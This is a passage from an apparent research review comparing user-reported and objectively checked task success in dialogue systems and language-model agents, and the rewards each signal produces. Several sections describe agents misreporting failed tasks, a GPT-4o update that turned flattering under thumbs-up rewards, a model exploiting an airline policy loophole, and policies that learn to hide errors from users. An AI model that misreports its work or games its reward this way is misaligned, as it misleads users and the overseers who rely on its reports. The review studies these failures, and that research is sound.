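Such claims may influence users. Li and colleagues looked at 205 runs in which the agent did worse on an action task than it had with the original instruction, leaving out runs where the user had asked it to stop early. Simulated users judged the task done in 55 percent of the runs where the agent misreported the outcome, compared with 41 percent of the others. The misreports may not have caused this difference, since agents may misreport more often on tasks that are harder for users to judge. Isolating the effect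 of confidence would require showing people the same failed run with either a confident or a hesitant closing message, chosen at random.

### Mistakes in the objective check

Some objective checks are so strict that they fail a system for omitting something the user never requested. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), a dialogue succeeds only if the system makes a reservation with the correct details. If the user thanks the system and leaves without asking for a reservation, the dialogue counts as complete but the task as failed.

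Li and colleagues measured how much an agent's success depends on the user's wording. The agent met 69 percent of the requirements on average when it received the original task instruction, and 44 percent when simulated users asked for the same task in their own words. The researchers then traced the cause of the loss in the 1,230 runs where the simulated user's request scored lower than the original instruction.

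| Main cause of the lower score | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user asked for but got a requirement wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the requirement | 17.1% |
| The user had asked the agent to stop before the final step | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped before the final step without being asked | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored a requirement the user had mentioned | 2.1% |

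Most of the losses were the agent's fault, but in 28 percent of these runs, the agent lost points for something the user never mentioned or for stopping when the user wanted it to. Agents could have learned some of the unstated requirements by asking, though only 24 percent of their questions were about one.

Asking questions could also lower the score. When the researchers required one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before acting, its completion rate on the original action tasks fell from 58.3 to 47.2 percent. In their replies, the simulated users had mentioned wishes that were not in the recorded goal.

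Other checks are too lenient. Blasband describes a trial in which technicians counted erroneous confirmations as successes because the system had accessed the database. τ-bench, a test for customer service agents, has a similar weakness. A program compares the final state of a database with the expected one, but sometimes the right response is to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing therefore passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks.

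The recorded goal can also be wrong. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) mentions an earlier review that found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, which a revised version corrected. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that a manual review of all 580 newly generated tasks found 101 (17 percent) that needed correction before release. A benchmark without such a review could easily contain enough faulty tasks to affect a comparison between two good agents.

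### Three restaurant calls

Which verdict is more trustworthy depends on what went wrong, as three invented calls illustrate. In each, the caller reports success but the recorded goal is not met.

In one call, the caller's task is to get a restaurant's address, phone number and postcode. The caller gets the first two but forgets to ask for the postcode. The objective verdict correctly marks the task incomplete, but the caller's verdict of success is a fairer judgment of the system. It also matches the definition in *Learning from Real Users*, under which a dialogue succeeds if the system gives all the information the user asks for about a suitable venue. If the caller had asked for the postcode and the system had ignored the question, the objective verdict would be more reliable, because the caller would have overlooked the system's failure. Researchers need the transcript to distinguish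 these situations, because a record showing only that the postcode was missing fits both.

In another call, the system confidently says that a restaurant is open until eleven, but the database lists nine. The caller has no reason to doubt the answer and counts the call a success. The objective verdict is right if the check compares the stated hour with the database, but a check that only requires the system to give some closing time would pass the call. If the database itself is out of date, both verdicts could be wrong, and the most reliable one would be a second report from the caller after visiting the restaurant.

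In the remaining call, the task is to find a Vietnamese restaurant. The system says there are none nearby and offers a Thai one, which the caller gladly accepts. If the caller is really looking for dinner, their verdict deserves more trust, because people can change their minds and the recorded goal does not allow for that. A paid caller's acceptance is weaker evidence, since they are not going to eat there. Neither kind of caller can tell whether the system was right about the Vietnamese restaurants. If the database contains one nearby, the caller accepted the alternative because of a false statement, and the call should count as a failure.

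### Whose verdict should count?

The main argument for the user's verdict is that, outside a laboratory, only the user knows the goal. *Learning from Real Users* points out that even the meaning of "success" in a dialogue is ambiguous. A recorded goal is at best a guess at what the user wants, and a strict comparison with it can reject good outcomes that the goal's writer did not foresee.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, give this argument some support. In their study, 451 people played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and then answered the question "Did the agent successfully complete your task?" Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that had failed the automatic check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those that had passed. So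 people were about as likely to report success whether or not the conversation had passed.

The agent passed the check in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. Combining these figures gives roughly 26 false successes and 21 false failures per hundred conversations, so the verdicts agreed a little more than half the time. In the Cambridge online trial, false successes were eight times as common as false failures.

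The question's wording may explain some of the false failures. Participants could answer "no" because of a policy the agent had clearly explained, and 81 percent of the conversations with that answer had passed the check. A customer whose refund the airline rightly refuses can truthfully say the task was not completed, even though the agent did what it should. Zhou and colleagues seem right to conclude that a pass-or-fail check misses much of what people care about, but their figures do not show that the participants were correct whenever they disagreed with the check. The participants were role-playing, and the researchers acknowledge that τ-bench has faulty tasks.

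The main argument for judging success by the recorded goal is that users cannot check the result. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people read 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers and rate the customer's satisfaction. The agent had failed the task in 57.5 percent of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, compared with 57.3 percent of the whole sample. A satisfactory rating therefore gave almost no information about whether the agent had succeeded.

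Access to evidence made a large difference when language models did the judging. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2 percent had failed. The failure rate was 32.7 percent among conversations approved by a model that was given neither the task nor the agent's actions, and 20.0 percent among those approved by a model that was given both and told to consider whether the agent resolved the task. The difference in instructions may explain part of this gap. The human raters were readers, not customers, and satisfaction is not the same as perceived success. Still, the results support the view that a conversation can seem successful to anyone who cannot see what the agent did.

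Users know best what they want, but they can be wrong about whether a restaurant closes at nine or whether an e-mail was sent. An evaluator can check those facts without knowing the user's goal, by comparing the system's statements with its database and its actions. In a laboratory, where the experimenters define the goal, an accurate objective check is a better measure of task completion than the user's judgment. With real users, it makes more sense to accept their view of the goal and check the facts separately.

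Success can also depend on a third party, such as the company whose policy the agent must follow. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench task in which the test expected the agent to refuse any change to a flight booking. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although the result was better for the customer. According to Anthropic's model card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, the model either cancelled the flight and booked another or upgraded the ticket to a class that allowed changes. It stopped doing this when the researchers stated that the policy was meant to prevent changes by any route. The customer would presumably report success, but their satisfaction does not show whether the agent served the airline properly.

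### Why users overlook more of a better system's failures

In the 2011 Cambridge trial, callers reported 26 percent of incomplete tasks as successes with the random policy and 68 percent with the simulator-trained one. Gašić and colleagues attribute the difference to the system's general behaviour, since failures are easier to miss when the system behaves sensibly than when it behaves erratically.

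A rival explanation is that a better policy fails in smaller ways. A random policy may never name a suitable pub, while a trained one may name the right pub but leave out its postcode. Callers would be far more likely to notice a missing pub than a missing postcode, so they would report more false successes with the better policy even if the system's general behaviour had no effect on their judgment.

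The difference between the explanations is clearer as a formula. If incomplete calls fall into several kinds of failure k, then

P(success report | incomplete) = Σₖ P(k | incomplete) × P(success report | k)

Gašić and colleagues' explanation is that a better policy changes how callers judge a given failure, P(success report | k), while the rival explanation is that it changes the mix of failures, P(k | incomplete).

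A change in the mix of failures could explain the difference by itself. As an invented example, suppose that under either policy, callers report success in 80 percent of calls where only a detail is missing and in 15 percent of calls where the system names no suitable venue. Missing details would then have to make up 17 percent of the random policy's failures and 82 percent of the trained policy's. That shift is large but not implausible.

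The call logs could show whether it happened. Researchers would sort the incomplete calls by what was missing and whether the caller had asked for it, then compare callers' success reports for the two policies within each group. If callers judged the same kind of failure alike under both policies, the mix of failures would explain the rise. If they were still more lenient with the better policy, its behaviour would be influencing their judgement. The published figures do not allow this comparison, because Gašić and colleagues show partial completion only for the online trial. The logs might not be enough either, since the random policy left only about 94 tasks incomplete.

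An experiment would be more convincing. A system could withhold one requested detail in every test call and behave erratically earlier in a randomly chosen half of them. Every caller would experience the same final failure, so any difference between the two groups' reports would come from the earlier behaviour.

The evidence slightly favours Gašić and colleagues. False failures made up a larger share of completed tasks under the random policy, and the size of the failure cannot explain the difference because those tasks were complete. But the result rests on only about four calls.

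More recently, Bodhwani and colleagues made an agent worse by changing settings such as its limits on length and number of steps. Its success rate fell from 66 to 5 percent, but satisfaction ratings barely changed. One version, which stopped in the middle of the task, completed nothing and still received the highest human rating of all the degraded versions, 4.6 out of 7. This suggests that people don't reliably notice large failures. A conversation that reads sensibly until it stops may not seem irrational, which would fit Gašić and colleagues' explanation, although these ratings again came from readers and measured satisfaction.

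Expectations might also contribute, because Cambridge callers could make up to 40 calls and would have learned how good the system usually was. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six language models and randomly varied whether the introduction described it accurately, as a better model or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. The description had no effect on the quality of what people produced with the model.

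Callers' expectations could have raised or lowered their success ratings in the Cambridge trial. A caller who expects a good system may assume that a doubtful call succeeded, but may also be more disappointed by an obvious mistake. In Morabito and colleagues' study, people who had expected too much lowered their ratings after using the model, and those who had expected too little raised them. They rated usefulness and intelligence, not task success, so a direct test would need to vary what callers hear about the system before a call and then ask whether the call succeeded.

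## Which of the two signals were dialogue systems rewarded on?

Researchers usually rewarded objective success when they knew the user's goal, either because they had assigned it or because they had programmed it into a simulated user. They could then check success easily, without asking anyone. Two systems learned from callers' reports of success even though the callers' goals were recorded, and two others combined both signals. With chat assistants, there is normally no recorded goal, and the reward comes largely from the opinions of people who are often not the users.

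| System | Year | Reward | Who or what supplied the success verdict | How researchers evaluated the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS, e-mail by telephone | 2000 | Weighted sum of completion, recognition, interruptions and rejections | The caller, answering yes or no | Callers' satisfaction and reported completion |
| NJFun, things to do in New Jersey | 2000 | +1 or −1 | The system's log, compared with the assigned task | The same check, plus callers' ratings |
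| Policies trained on Communicator calls | 2005 | 100 for actual completion, 100 for perceived completion, plus ratings, less length | The call records and the callers | Slots filled and confirmed with a simulated user |
| TownInfo, using a policy from Communicator calls | 2006 | No new training | None | Users' reports |
| Cambridge systems trained in simulation | 2011, 2014 | 20 for success, less turns | The simulated user's known goal | Callers' reports, and in 2011 also the assigned task |
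| Cambridge system trained on live calls | 2011 | 20 for success, less turns | The caller, pressing a key | Callers' reports and the assigned task |
| Cambridge system trained on live calls where the verdicts agreed | 2014 | 20 for success, less turns | Caller and assigned task together | Callers' reports |
| Neural film-ticket system, Deep Dyna-Q | 2018 | 80 for success, −40 for failure, less turns | The simulated user's known goal | The same check, then people's reports |
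| Chat assistant, InstructGPT | 2022 | Score from a model of people's preferences | Paid raters | Mainly paid raters |
| Coding agent, DeepSWE | 2025 | 1 or 0 | Software tests | Software tests |
| Update to the chat assistant GPT-4o | 2025 | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, added to other signals | Users, among others | Automatic tests, expert testers and a trial with users |

The last two columns often differ. A system could learn from one signal and be evaluated on the other, so its published "success rate" may not measure what it was trained to increase.

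### ELVIS

ELVIS, the telephone e-mail system from the 1998 PARADISE study, was among the first dialogue systems to learn from conversations with people. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2011; first published in 2000) describes the experiment. In training, 73 people made three calls each, and ELVIS chose at random how to run the conversation, summarise a folder and read out several matching messages. For example, it could lead the caller step by step ("Say Read, Summarize, or say Help for more options") or let the caller say what they wanted.

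Walker did not choose the reward by hand. She fitted a PARADISE equation that predicted callers' satisfaction, and used its output as the reward for each of the 219 calls:

Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

Recognition scores how much of the caller's meaning the speech recogniser captured. The last two terms are the share of utterances in which the caller talked over the system and the share in which the system rejected what it had heard. Completion is 1 if the caller answered yes when asked whether they had completed the task and 0 if they answered no, so the success term reflects perceived rather than objective success.

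Walker could have measured task success with kappa, since callers again filled in a web form with what they had learned. She explains in a footnote that she used perceived success because earlier results had shown it to be the better predictor of satisfaction. Under the PARADISE framework, which aims to maximise satisfaction, a measure that predicts satisfaction well is preferable even if it is often wrong about the task.

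The equation gives recognition the largest weight, but a caller's answer still had a large effect on the reward for a single call. Walker normalised each measure before fitting. If she divided by the standard deviation, as is usual, a yes instead of a no added about 0.76 to the reward, since 85 percent of training callers said yes. Recognition would have to improve by 1.4 standard deviations to add as much. The equation explained 39 percent of the variation in satisfaction. It does not include call length, so ELVIS was not directly rewarded for being quick.

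ELVIS learned to lead the caller and to read out the first matching message at once. Six new people then made 18 calls to the resulting system. Average satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7 on a scale that ran up to 40, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), although average call length also rose, from 312 to 369 seconds. Reported completion rose from 85 to 94 percent, or 17 of the 18 calls, but one more "no" would have lowered it to 89 percent. Walker gives no kappa for either phase, so we can't tell whether callers found the right messages more often.

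The learned policy also relied on a known goal, because it summarised folders differently depending on how much of the assigned task the caller had finished. ELVIS could track that progress only because the experimenters had set the task. Walker wanted a system that would work outside the laboratory, so she dropped that distinction from the tested version.

### NJFun

The same AT&T group did the opposite with NJFun. Singh and colleagues used Binary Completion as the reward, which was 1 for an exact match with the task and −1 otherwise, so a wrong town and a missing town both scored −1. NJFun received the reward only at the end of the call, with no penalty for the number of turns.

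*Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management*, the companion paper on the experiment by Litman, Kearns and colleagues, gives the reward as 1 or 0 instead of 1 or −1, but this makes no difference to what NJFun would learn. Every call ends in one of the two results, so the 1/−1 reward is always twice the 1/0 reward minus 1, and the same policy maximises both. An average 1/−1 reward of r corresponds to a completion rate of (1 + r)/2.

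NJFun learned how much freedom to give the caller when asking for a slot, and whether to confirm a value after hearing it. It could ask "How may I help you?" or instruct the caller to name an activity from a list. It had two options in each of 42 situations, so there were 2⁴² possible policies, or more than four trillion. Singh and colleagues kept the learning problem small by describing a conversation with only seven features, including the recogniser's confidence, the number of attempts so far and whether there had been trouble earlier.

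NJFun's callers were AT&T employees with no connection to the project, and each had the same six tasks. In the training phase, 54 of them made 311 calls, and NJFun chose at random between its two options. The researchers counted how often each choice led to each next situation and used those counts to calculate the policy with the highest expected reward. That policy opens with "How may I help you?", becomes more directive when it has to ask again, and mainly confirms values the recogniser was unsure of, whereas ELVIS had learned to lead from the start. The two systems had different recognisers and tasks as well as different rewards, so this difference can't be attributed to the reward.

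A new group of 21 employees then made 124 calls to the system with the learned policy.

| Measure | Scale | Random choices | Learned policy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the task (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Match with credit for missing values | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Accuracy of recognised values | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's feedback: bad, so-so or good | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
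| Easy to find the place | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| NJFun understood me | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Completion rose from 52 to 64 percent, just short of the conventional threshold for significance. Both related measures from the logs also improved. None of the callers' ratings changed significantly. Their feedback on the web form after each call became slightly less positive, and Litman and colleagues' total of the survey answers was nearly the same in both phases, at 13.38 and 13.29 out of 20.

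The trial was too small to rule out that a better match between query and task pleases callers a little, but its data are hard to reconcile with ratings that depend only on that match. The published p-value implies that the true change in feedback was between about −0.24 and +0.10. If callers had said "good" whenever the query matched the task and "bad" whenever it did not, their feedback would have risen by 0.226, the same as the reward.

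Singh and colleagues also noticed that the ratings "move to the middle", with fewer callers giving the learned policy very high or very low marks. They had no firm explanation. One possible reason is that NJFun behaved at random during training, so the same caller could have an easy conversation and then an awkward one, while test callers used a consistent system. That would not explain why extra successes failed to raise the average rating.

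The survey asked callers whether they had completed the task, but neither paper reports their answers, so it is unclear from them whether perceived success rose along with the exact matches. A caller could reasonably have said yes after some calls that earned −1, for example if a search of the whole state happened to include the right winery.

The gain in completion was also uneven. On a caller's first two tasks, the learned policy had a completion rate of 55 percent, against 66 percent for random choice, though this difference could be chance. On the other four tasks, the rates were 69 percent and 46 percent (p < 0.001). Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suited callers with some practice because most training calls came from such callers.

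They also compared the learned policy with simple fixed ones, using the training calls in which NJFun's random choices happened to match each policy. The 12 calls that matched the learned policy had an average reward of 0.67. The best fixed policy, which always asks open questions and always confirms, averaged 0.27 over 11 calls. This comparison favors the learned policy because the researchers had selected it using the same calls. With new callers it scored 0.274, about the same as the best fixed policy, so the experiment is stronger evidence that learning beat random choice than that it beat a sensible hand-designed policy.

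### Communicator calls and TownInfo

Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2005), at the University of Edinburgh, rewarded both perceived and actual task success in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data*. They trained policies on 697 recorded calls to four of the Communicator flight-booking systems. A call earned 100 points if the task was recorded as actually completed and another 100 if the caller believed it was complete. Four ratings by the caller, for example of how easy the task was, could add as many as 132 more. The reward function subtracted one point for every state of the conversation except the last.

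An agreed success therefore earned 200 points before ratings and length, and a false success earned 100. The calls averaged about 74 states, which subtracted 73 points, so a false success of average length earned only 27 points before ratings. A caller who wrongly thinks the call succeeded may also rate it highly, which would raise that total.

It is unclear how much this reward influenced the policies. The researchers could not try out new behaviour on callers, and a policy that departs from the recorded systems quickly reaches situations the records don't cover. They therefore combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the recorded systems, and varied the balance. In tests with a simulated user, they scored each policy by the slots it filled and confirmed, minus the length of the dialogue. The policy trained only by imitation scored 114.2, the three that made some use of the reward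 scored between 96.0 and 101.3, and the best Communicator system scored 83.2. The widely quoted result, that the learned policy was 37 percent better than the best existing system, therefore comes from a policy that did not use the reward.

*Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets* (Henderson, Lemon and Georgila, 2008), a later version of the work, used the full 2001 collection of 1,683 calls. Its combined method outperformed both pure imitation and pure reinforcement learning. The reward again included 100 points each for perceived and objective success.

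Between these two papers, Lemon and colleagues tried a policy from the 2005 work on real people in the TownInfo test. To transfer it from flights to hotels, bars and restaurants, they treated it as a general method for filling up to four slots and changed what the slots held. Asking for the destination city became asking for the type of food, and the departure date became the price. They marked the fourth slot, the city of origin, as already known. They compared this policy with a hand-written one. The two systems were otherwise identical, and both also showed results on a map.

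Each of the 18 users did five tasks with each policy, and half the users started with the learned one. Perceived completion was significantly higher with the learned policy, at 81.8 percent against 67.6 (p < 0.03). Its dialogues were also shorter, averaging 11.6 system turns against 14.9 (p < 0.01). The researchers combined the two measures in a score that gave 100 points for perceived completion and subtracted one point per system turn. They reported scores of 74.9 for the learned policy and 60.5 for the other, but the printed averages would give 70.2 and 52.7. The learned policy is ahead either way, but the discrepancy is unexplained.

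Lemon and colleagues identified two features of the learned policy that helped. It confirmed less often than the hand-written policy, which confirmed everything, explicitly or implicitly. It could also leave a slot empty and move on, whereas the hand-written policy kept returning to unfilled slots, which caused trouble for users whose speech was recognised poorly. Skipping a slot did little harm because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so at worst the system presented all six options, including the right one. The researchers note that this would work less well with a much larger database.

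They did not report objective completion, although they may have been able to calculate it. Checking the place names that users wrote down against the database would have given partial completion. Without that check, the 14-point gain could come from more objective successes, a larger surplus of false successes over false failures, or both.

Objective success may well have gone up, because fewer pointless confirmations leave fewer opportunities for a conversation to break down, and a user who hears all six bars can choose the right one. But a confirmation also lets a user find out that the system has misheard. If the recogniser returned "cheap" for "any price" and the system did not check, the user might accept a cheap hotel without knowing that the search had been narrower than requested. A wrong location would be easier to spot, because the system showed it on the map. The Cambridge comparison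 of three policies offers some reassurance, since reported and objective success rose by similar amounts, but that trial involved much larger differences in quality.

Lemon and colleagues also compared their TownInfo results with NJFun's. They described their hand-written policy's 67.6 percent as comparable to the 52 percent of NJFun's random baseline, and said their rise to 81.8 percent compared favourably with NJFun's rise to 64. NJFun's figures measure exact matches with an assigned task, while TownInfo's are based on users' answers to a question about one item. In the Cambridge trials, reported success exceeded full completion by around 20 points on the same calls, which is more than the 15.6-point difference between the two baselines.

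### Cambridge: simulated and real callers

Learning methods of the time often needed far more conversations than any laboratory could pay for. The Cambridge group's earlier algorithms needed 100,000 or more, and trained on conversations with simulated users. *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation* (Gašić and Young, 2014) used the usual reward of 20 points for success minus one for each turn. The group's newer method learned from about a tenth as many dialogues by assuming that similar situations call for similar actions.

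A simulator can determine exactly whether a dialogue succeeded, but only for a simulated user. Gašić and Young tested policies trained in simulation with paid callers from Mechanical Turk, who were assigned tasks and stated on a form whether they thought the dialogue had succeeded. Callers reported success in 93.5 percent of dialogues with the policy trained on 10,000 simulated dialogues, and in 91.2 percent with the same method trained to completion. The difference is within the range of chance, but the extra training did not help. Gašić and Young suspect that the longer-trained policy had learned to exploit habits of the simulated user that people do not share. The published results for these callers contain no objective success rate, so policies rewarded for objective success were evaluated with people only on perceived success.

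The 2011 trial by Gašić and colleagues trained a policy with callers instead of a simulated user, and the callers' key presses determined the success part of the reward. After 680 calls, callers rated this policy nearly as highly as the one trained in simulation.

This trial also recorded the goals, but the researchers wanted to show that a system could learn directly from people, without the expense of building a simulator. In public use, often only the user knows the goal, as Su notes in a doctoral thesis on the same line of work. The trial imitated that situation, but because its tasks were assigned, the callers' verdicts could be checked against the recorded goals.

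By the 2014 paper, the group no longer trusted the key presses enough to use them alone. Gašić and Young computed both success signals at the end of each live call and trained the system only on the calls where the two signals agreed, which was 1,081 of 1,274, or 85 percent. Agreement was well above the 70 percent in the 2011 trial, though the newer system was also better and had a different design.

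### Neural systems trained in simulation

When researchers began to replace these methods with neural networks, which need a lot of data, they mostly kept the simulated users and with them the objective reward. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018), a typical example, trained a system to book cinema tickets. The system gained 80 points for booking tickets that satisfied the simulated user's constraints, lost 40 for failing, and lost one point for every turn. People also tried the system with assigned goals and judged at the end whether the dialogue had succeeded. As in earlier work, the system learned from a program's judgment of success, while researchers used human judgments for at least part of the evaluation.

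The neural systems could hold many thousands of practice dialogues, so they had more freedom than TownInfo and NJFun to discover unexpected behaviour. That makes an error in the reward more serious. With a simulated user, the success verdict is unlikely to be wrong, and the error is more likely to be in the simulated user's behaviour, as Gašić and Young's result suggests.

### Language-model agents and chat assistants

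Today's agents that write software or operate other programs are mostly rewarded on objective success. DeepSWE, a coding agent that Agentica and Together AI released in 2025, received 1 if its change to a program passed the project's tests and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's 2025 account of its R1 models describes comparing final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones and running generated code on test cases. Customer-service agents can be trained in the same way, with a language model playing the customer and a database check like τ-bench's providing the reward.

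With these rewards, as with NJFun's, somebody writes down the required end result in advance, and a program compares the actual result with it. They are easy to apply to millions of attempts, and an agent cannot earn them just by persuading the user. But any fault in the written goal, such as those reviewers found in τ-bench, makes the reward faulty too, and an agent may find a way to pass a test without doing the work.

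Most conversations with a chat assistant have no objective check of success. If someone asks for help with a difficult letter, there is no database entry to compare the letter with. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for such cases in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues paid raters to rank several replies to the same request, trained a separate model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward.

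The raters' verdict is an opinion, like the user's, but the raters didn't make the request and had to infer from its wording what the user wanted. Their verdict is therefore neither perceived nor objective success in the sense used for the telephone systems. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' reading of a request could differ from what its author intended. The readers in the GAUGE study were in a similar position. A rater may take more time and care than the user, and can follow instructions to check facts, but cannot know whether the letter worked.

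Dialogue systems have also been rewarded on users' own ratings. In May 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an April update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to existing signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. Companies disclose little about how they weight such signals, so it is hard to say how much users' ratings count in the assistants now in use.

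A thumbs-up is also a less precise measure than the Cambridge key press. The callers in 2011 were assigned a task and asked to judge every call afterwards. ChatGPT's users give feedback only if they choose to, usually on a single reply, and perhaps before they have tried the advice. A thumbs-up could mean either that the reply solved their problem or that it was pleasant to read.

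## What does a reward based on the user's verdict pay for?

A system rewarded on the user's verdict gets the reward whenever the user reports success, whether it completed the task or failed and left the user thinking it had succeeded. The value of each outcome depends on how well users can tell the two apart, and can be calculated with simple algebra.

### The expected reward

Suppose a dialogue policy completes the task in a share c of its calls. Let t be the chance that a caller reports success when the task is complete, and f the chance that a caller reports success when it is not. Over many calls, the share with a success report is tc + f(1 − c), which rearranges to f + (t − f)c. The usual reward is 20 points for success minus one point per turn, so if N is the average number of turns, the expected reward per call is

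20[f + (t − f)c] − N

Here 20f is the success reward the policy would receive if it never completed a task, 20(t − f)c is the reward that completing tasks adds, and N is the penalty for length, which is the same whoever judges success. For an objective check that made no mistakes, t = 1 and f = 0, so the formula becomes 20c − N.

In the 2011 Cambridge online trial, the system completed 53.8% of calls. Callers judged 94% of the completed calls and 57% of the incomplete ones successful, which gives an average reward of 15.4 points per call before the deduction for turns. A policy that completed no calls would still earn 11.4 points per call if callers kept judging incomplete calls the same way.

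Turning one incomplete call into a complete one adds 20(t − f) points. Each turn subtracts one point, so completing the call is worth at most 20(t − f) extra turns.

| Source of the verdict | t − f | Value of one more completed task, in turns | Rise in completion needed to justify one extra turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate objective check | 1 | 20 | 5 points |
| Callers, random policy | 0.54 | 10.8 | 9 points |
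| Callers, policy learned online | 0.37 | 7.4 | 14 points |
| Callers, policy trained on a simulated user | 0.26 | 5.2 | 19 points |

For example, a confirmation question that takes one turn and raises completion by 10 percentage points is well worth asking if the reward uses an accurate check of task success. If callers instead judge success as they did for the simulator-trained policy, the question loses one point for the extra turn and gains about half a point, so a learning system would do better to drop it.

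### If the system cannot change t and f

Some errors in a reward are random, meaning their probability depends only on whether the task is complete. In that case t and f are constants, so 20f is the same for every policy and doesn't affect which policy gets the highest reward. As long as t is greater than f, the user's verdict ranks policies of equal length correctly.

A reward based on the user's verdict can rank policies wrongly when their dialogues differ in length. Dividing the rest of the formula by t − f gives 20c − N/(t − f), which is the objective reward with a larger penalty for each turn. At t − f = 0.26, the penalty is 3.8 points per turn instead of one. Suppose one policy completes 70 percent of tasks in seven turns and another completes 60 percent in six. With an accurate check of task success, the longer policy earns 7 points and the shorter one 6. With the callers' verdicts,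 they earn 10.2 and 10.7, so the policy that completes fewer tasks gets the higher reward.

Research on language models has reached the same formula. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to write programs from a checker that makes random mistakes. They show that the model improves when t − f, known in statistics as Youden's index, is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. In their analysis, any positive index eventually leads to the same final accuracy, but a smaller one makes learning slower.

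That conclusion assumes that success is the only thing training rewards or penalises. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that when training also penalises moving too far from the starting model, random errors in the success signal lower the final success rate, however long training lasts. The errors weaken the reward for being right but not the penalty. The per-turn penalty in a dialogue system has the same effect.

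Random error also slows learning. Gašić and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning in theory needs only the expected reward, but that this assumes unlimited data. In their simulations, giving the system an inaccurate reward 30 percent of the time did much more damage than errors in understanding the user at rates of up to 50 percent. If "inaccurate" means reversed, t − f in that test was 0.4, close to the 0.37 of the live trial. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) gives an upper bound on the data needed by a learner that knows the error rates and corrects for them. The bound grows with 1/(t − f)², which is about 7 for the online trial and 15 for the simulator-trained policy.

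The index can also fall to about zero. When Zhou and colleagues had people play customers in τ-bench tasks, t was about 0.67 and f about 0.71. A system that learned from those verdicts would have received no more reward for passing the automatic check than for failing it, and perhaps slightly less.

### If the system can change t and f

A policy can change f even if callers never change how they judge a given failure, because some failures are easier to notice than others. Young, Schatzmann and colleagues, in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, include a conversation in which the system at first treats a request for a restaurant as a request for a hotel. Before recommending a Russian restaurant, it asks five questions about what it has heard.

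Without those questions, the system might have offered the caller a hotel, and the caller would surely have noticed. If only 5 percent of callers would report success after such a mistake, preventing it is worth 20 × (0.94 − 0.05), or about 18 turns. Now suppose the system mishears the price range instead, and 90 percent of callers overlook the mistake. Preventing it is worth only 0.8 of a turn, so even a question that always prevents it isn't worth the turn it takes. These percentages are invented, but in general a reward based on the user's verdict gives nearly full credit for avoiding visible errors and almost none for avoiding invisible ones. A system that learns from this reward will tend to replace visible errors with invisible ones, and f will rise.

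Raising f increases the expected reward by 20(1 − c) points per unit, because f affects only the incomplete calls. For the simulator-trained policy, c is 0.637, so raising f by 0.10, from 0.68 to 0.78, would add 20 × 0.363 × 0.10, or 0.73 points. To gain the same amount by completing more tasks, the policy would have to raise c by 0.73/5.2, or 0.14, from 64 percent of tasks to 78 percent. The rise in c equivalent to a 0.10 rise in f is 0.15 for the random policy and 0.12 for the online one.

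The change also reinforces itself, because a higher f reduces the reward for completing tasks. Once f is 0.78, one more completed task is worth only 3.2 turns instead of 5.2, and if f reached t, completion would earn nothing. Raising t earns 20c points per unit, but it is less of a worry because the system would do it by avoiding things that make callers report a completed task as a failure, such as behaving erratically.

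In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalised the general problem that a learner may come to prefer situations in which a faulty signal gives it a high reward, although the true reward is small. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of error with random error. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a checker in which they had planted faults. When the checker made mistakes at random, the models learned more slowly but reached about the same level.

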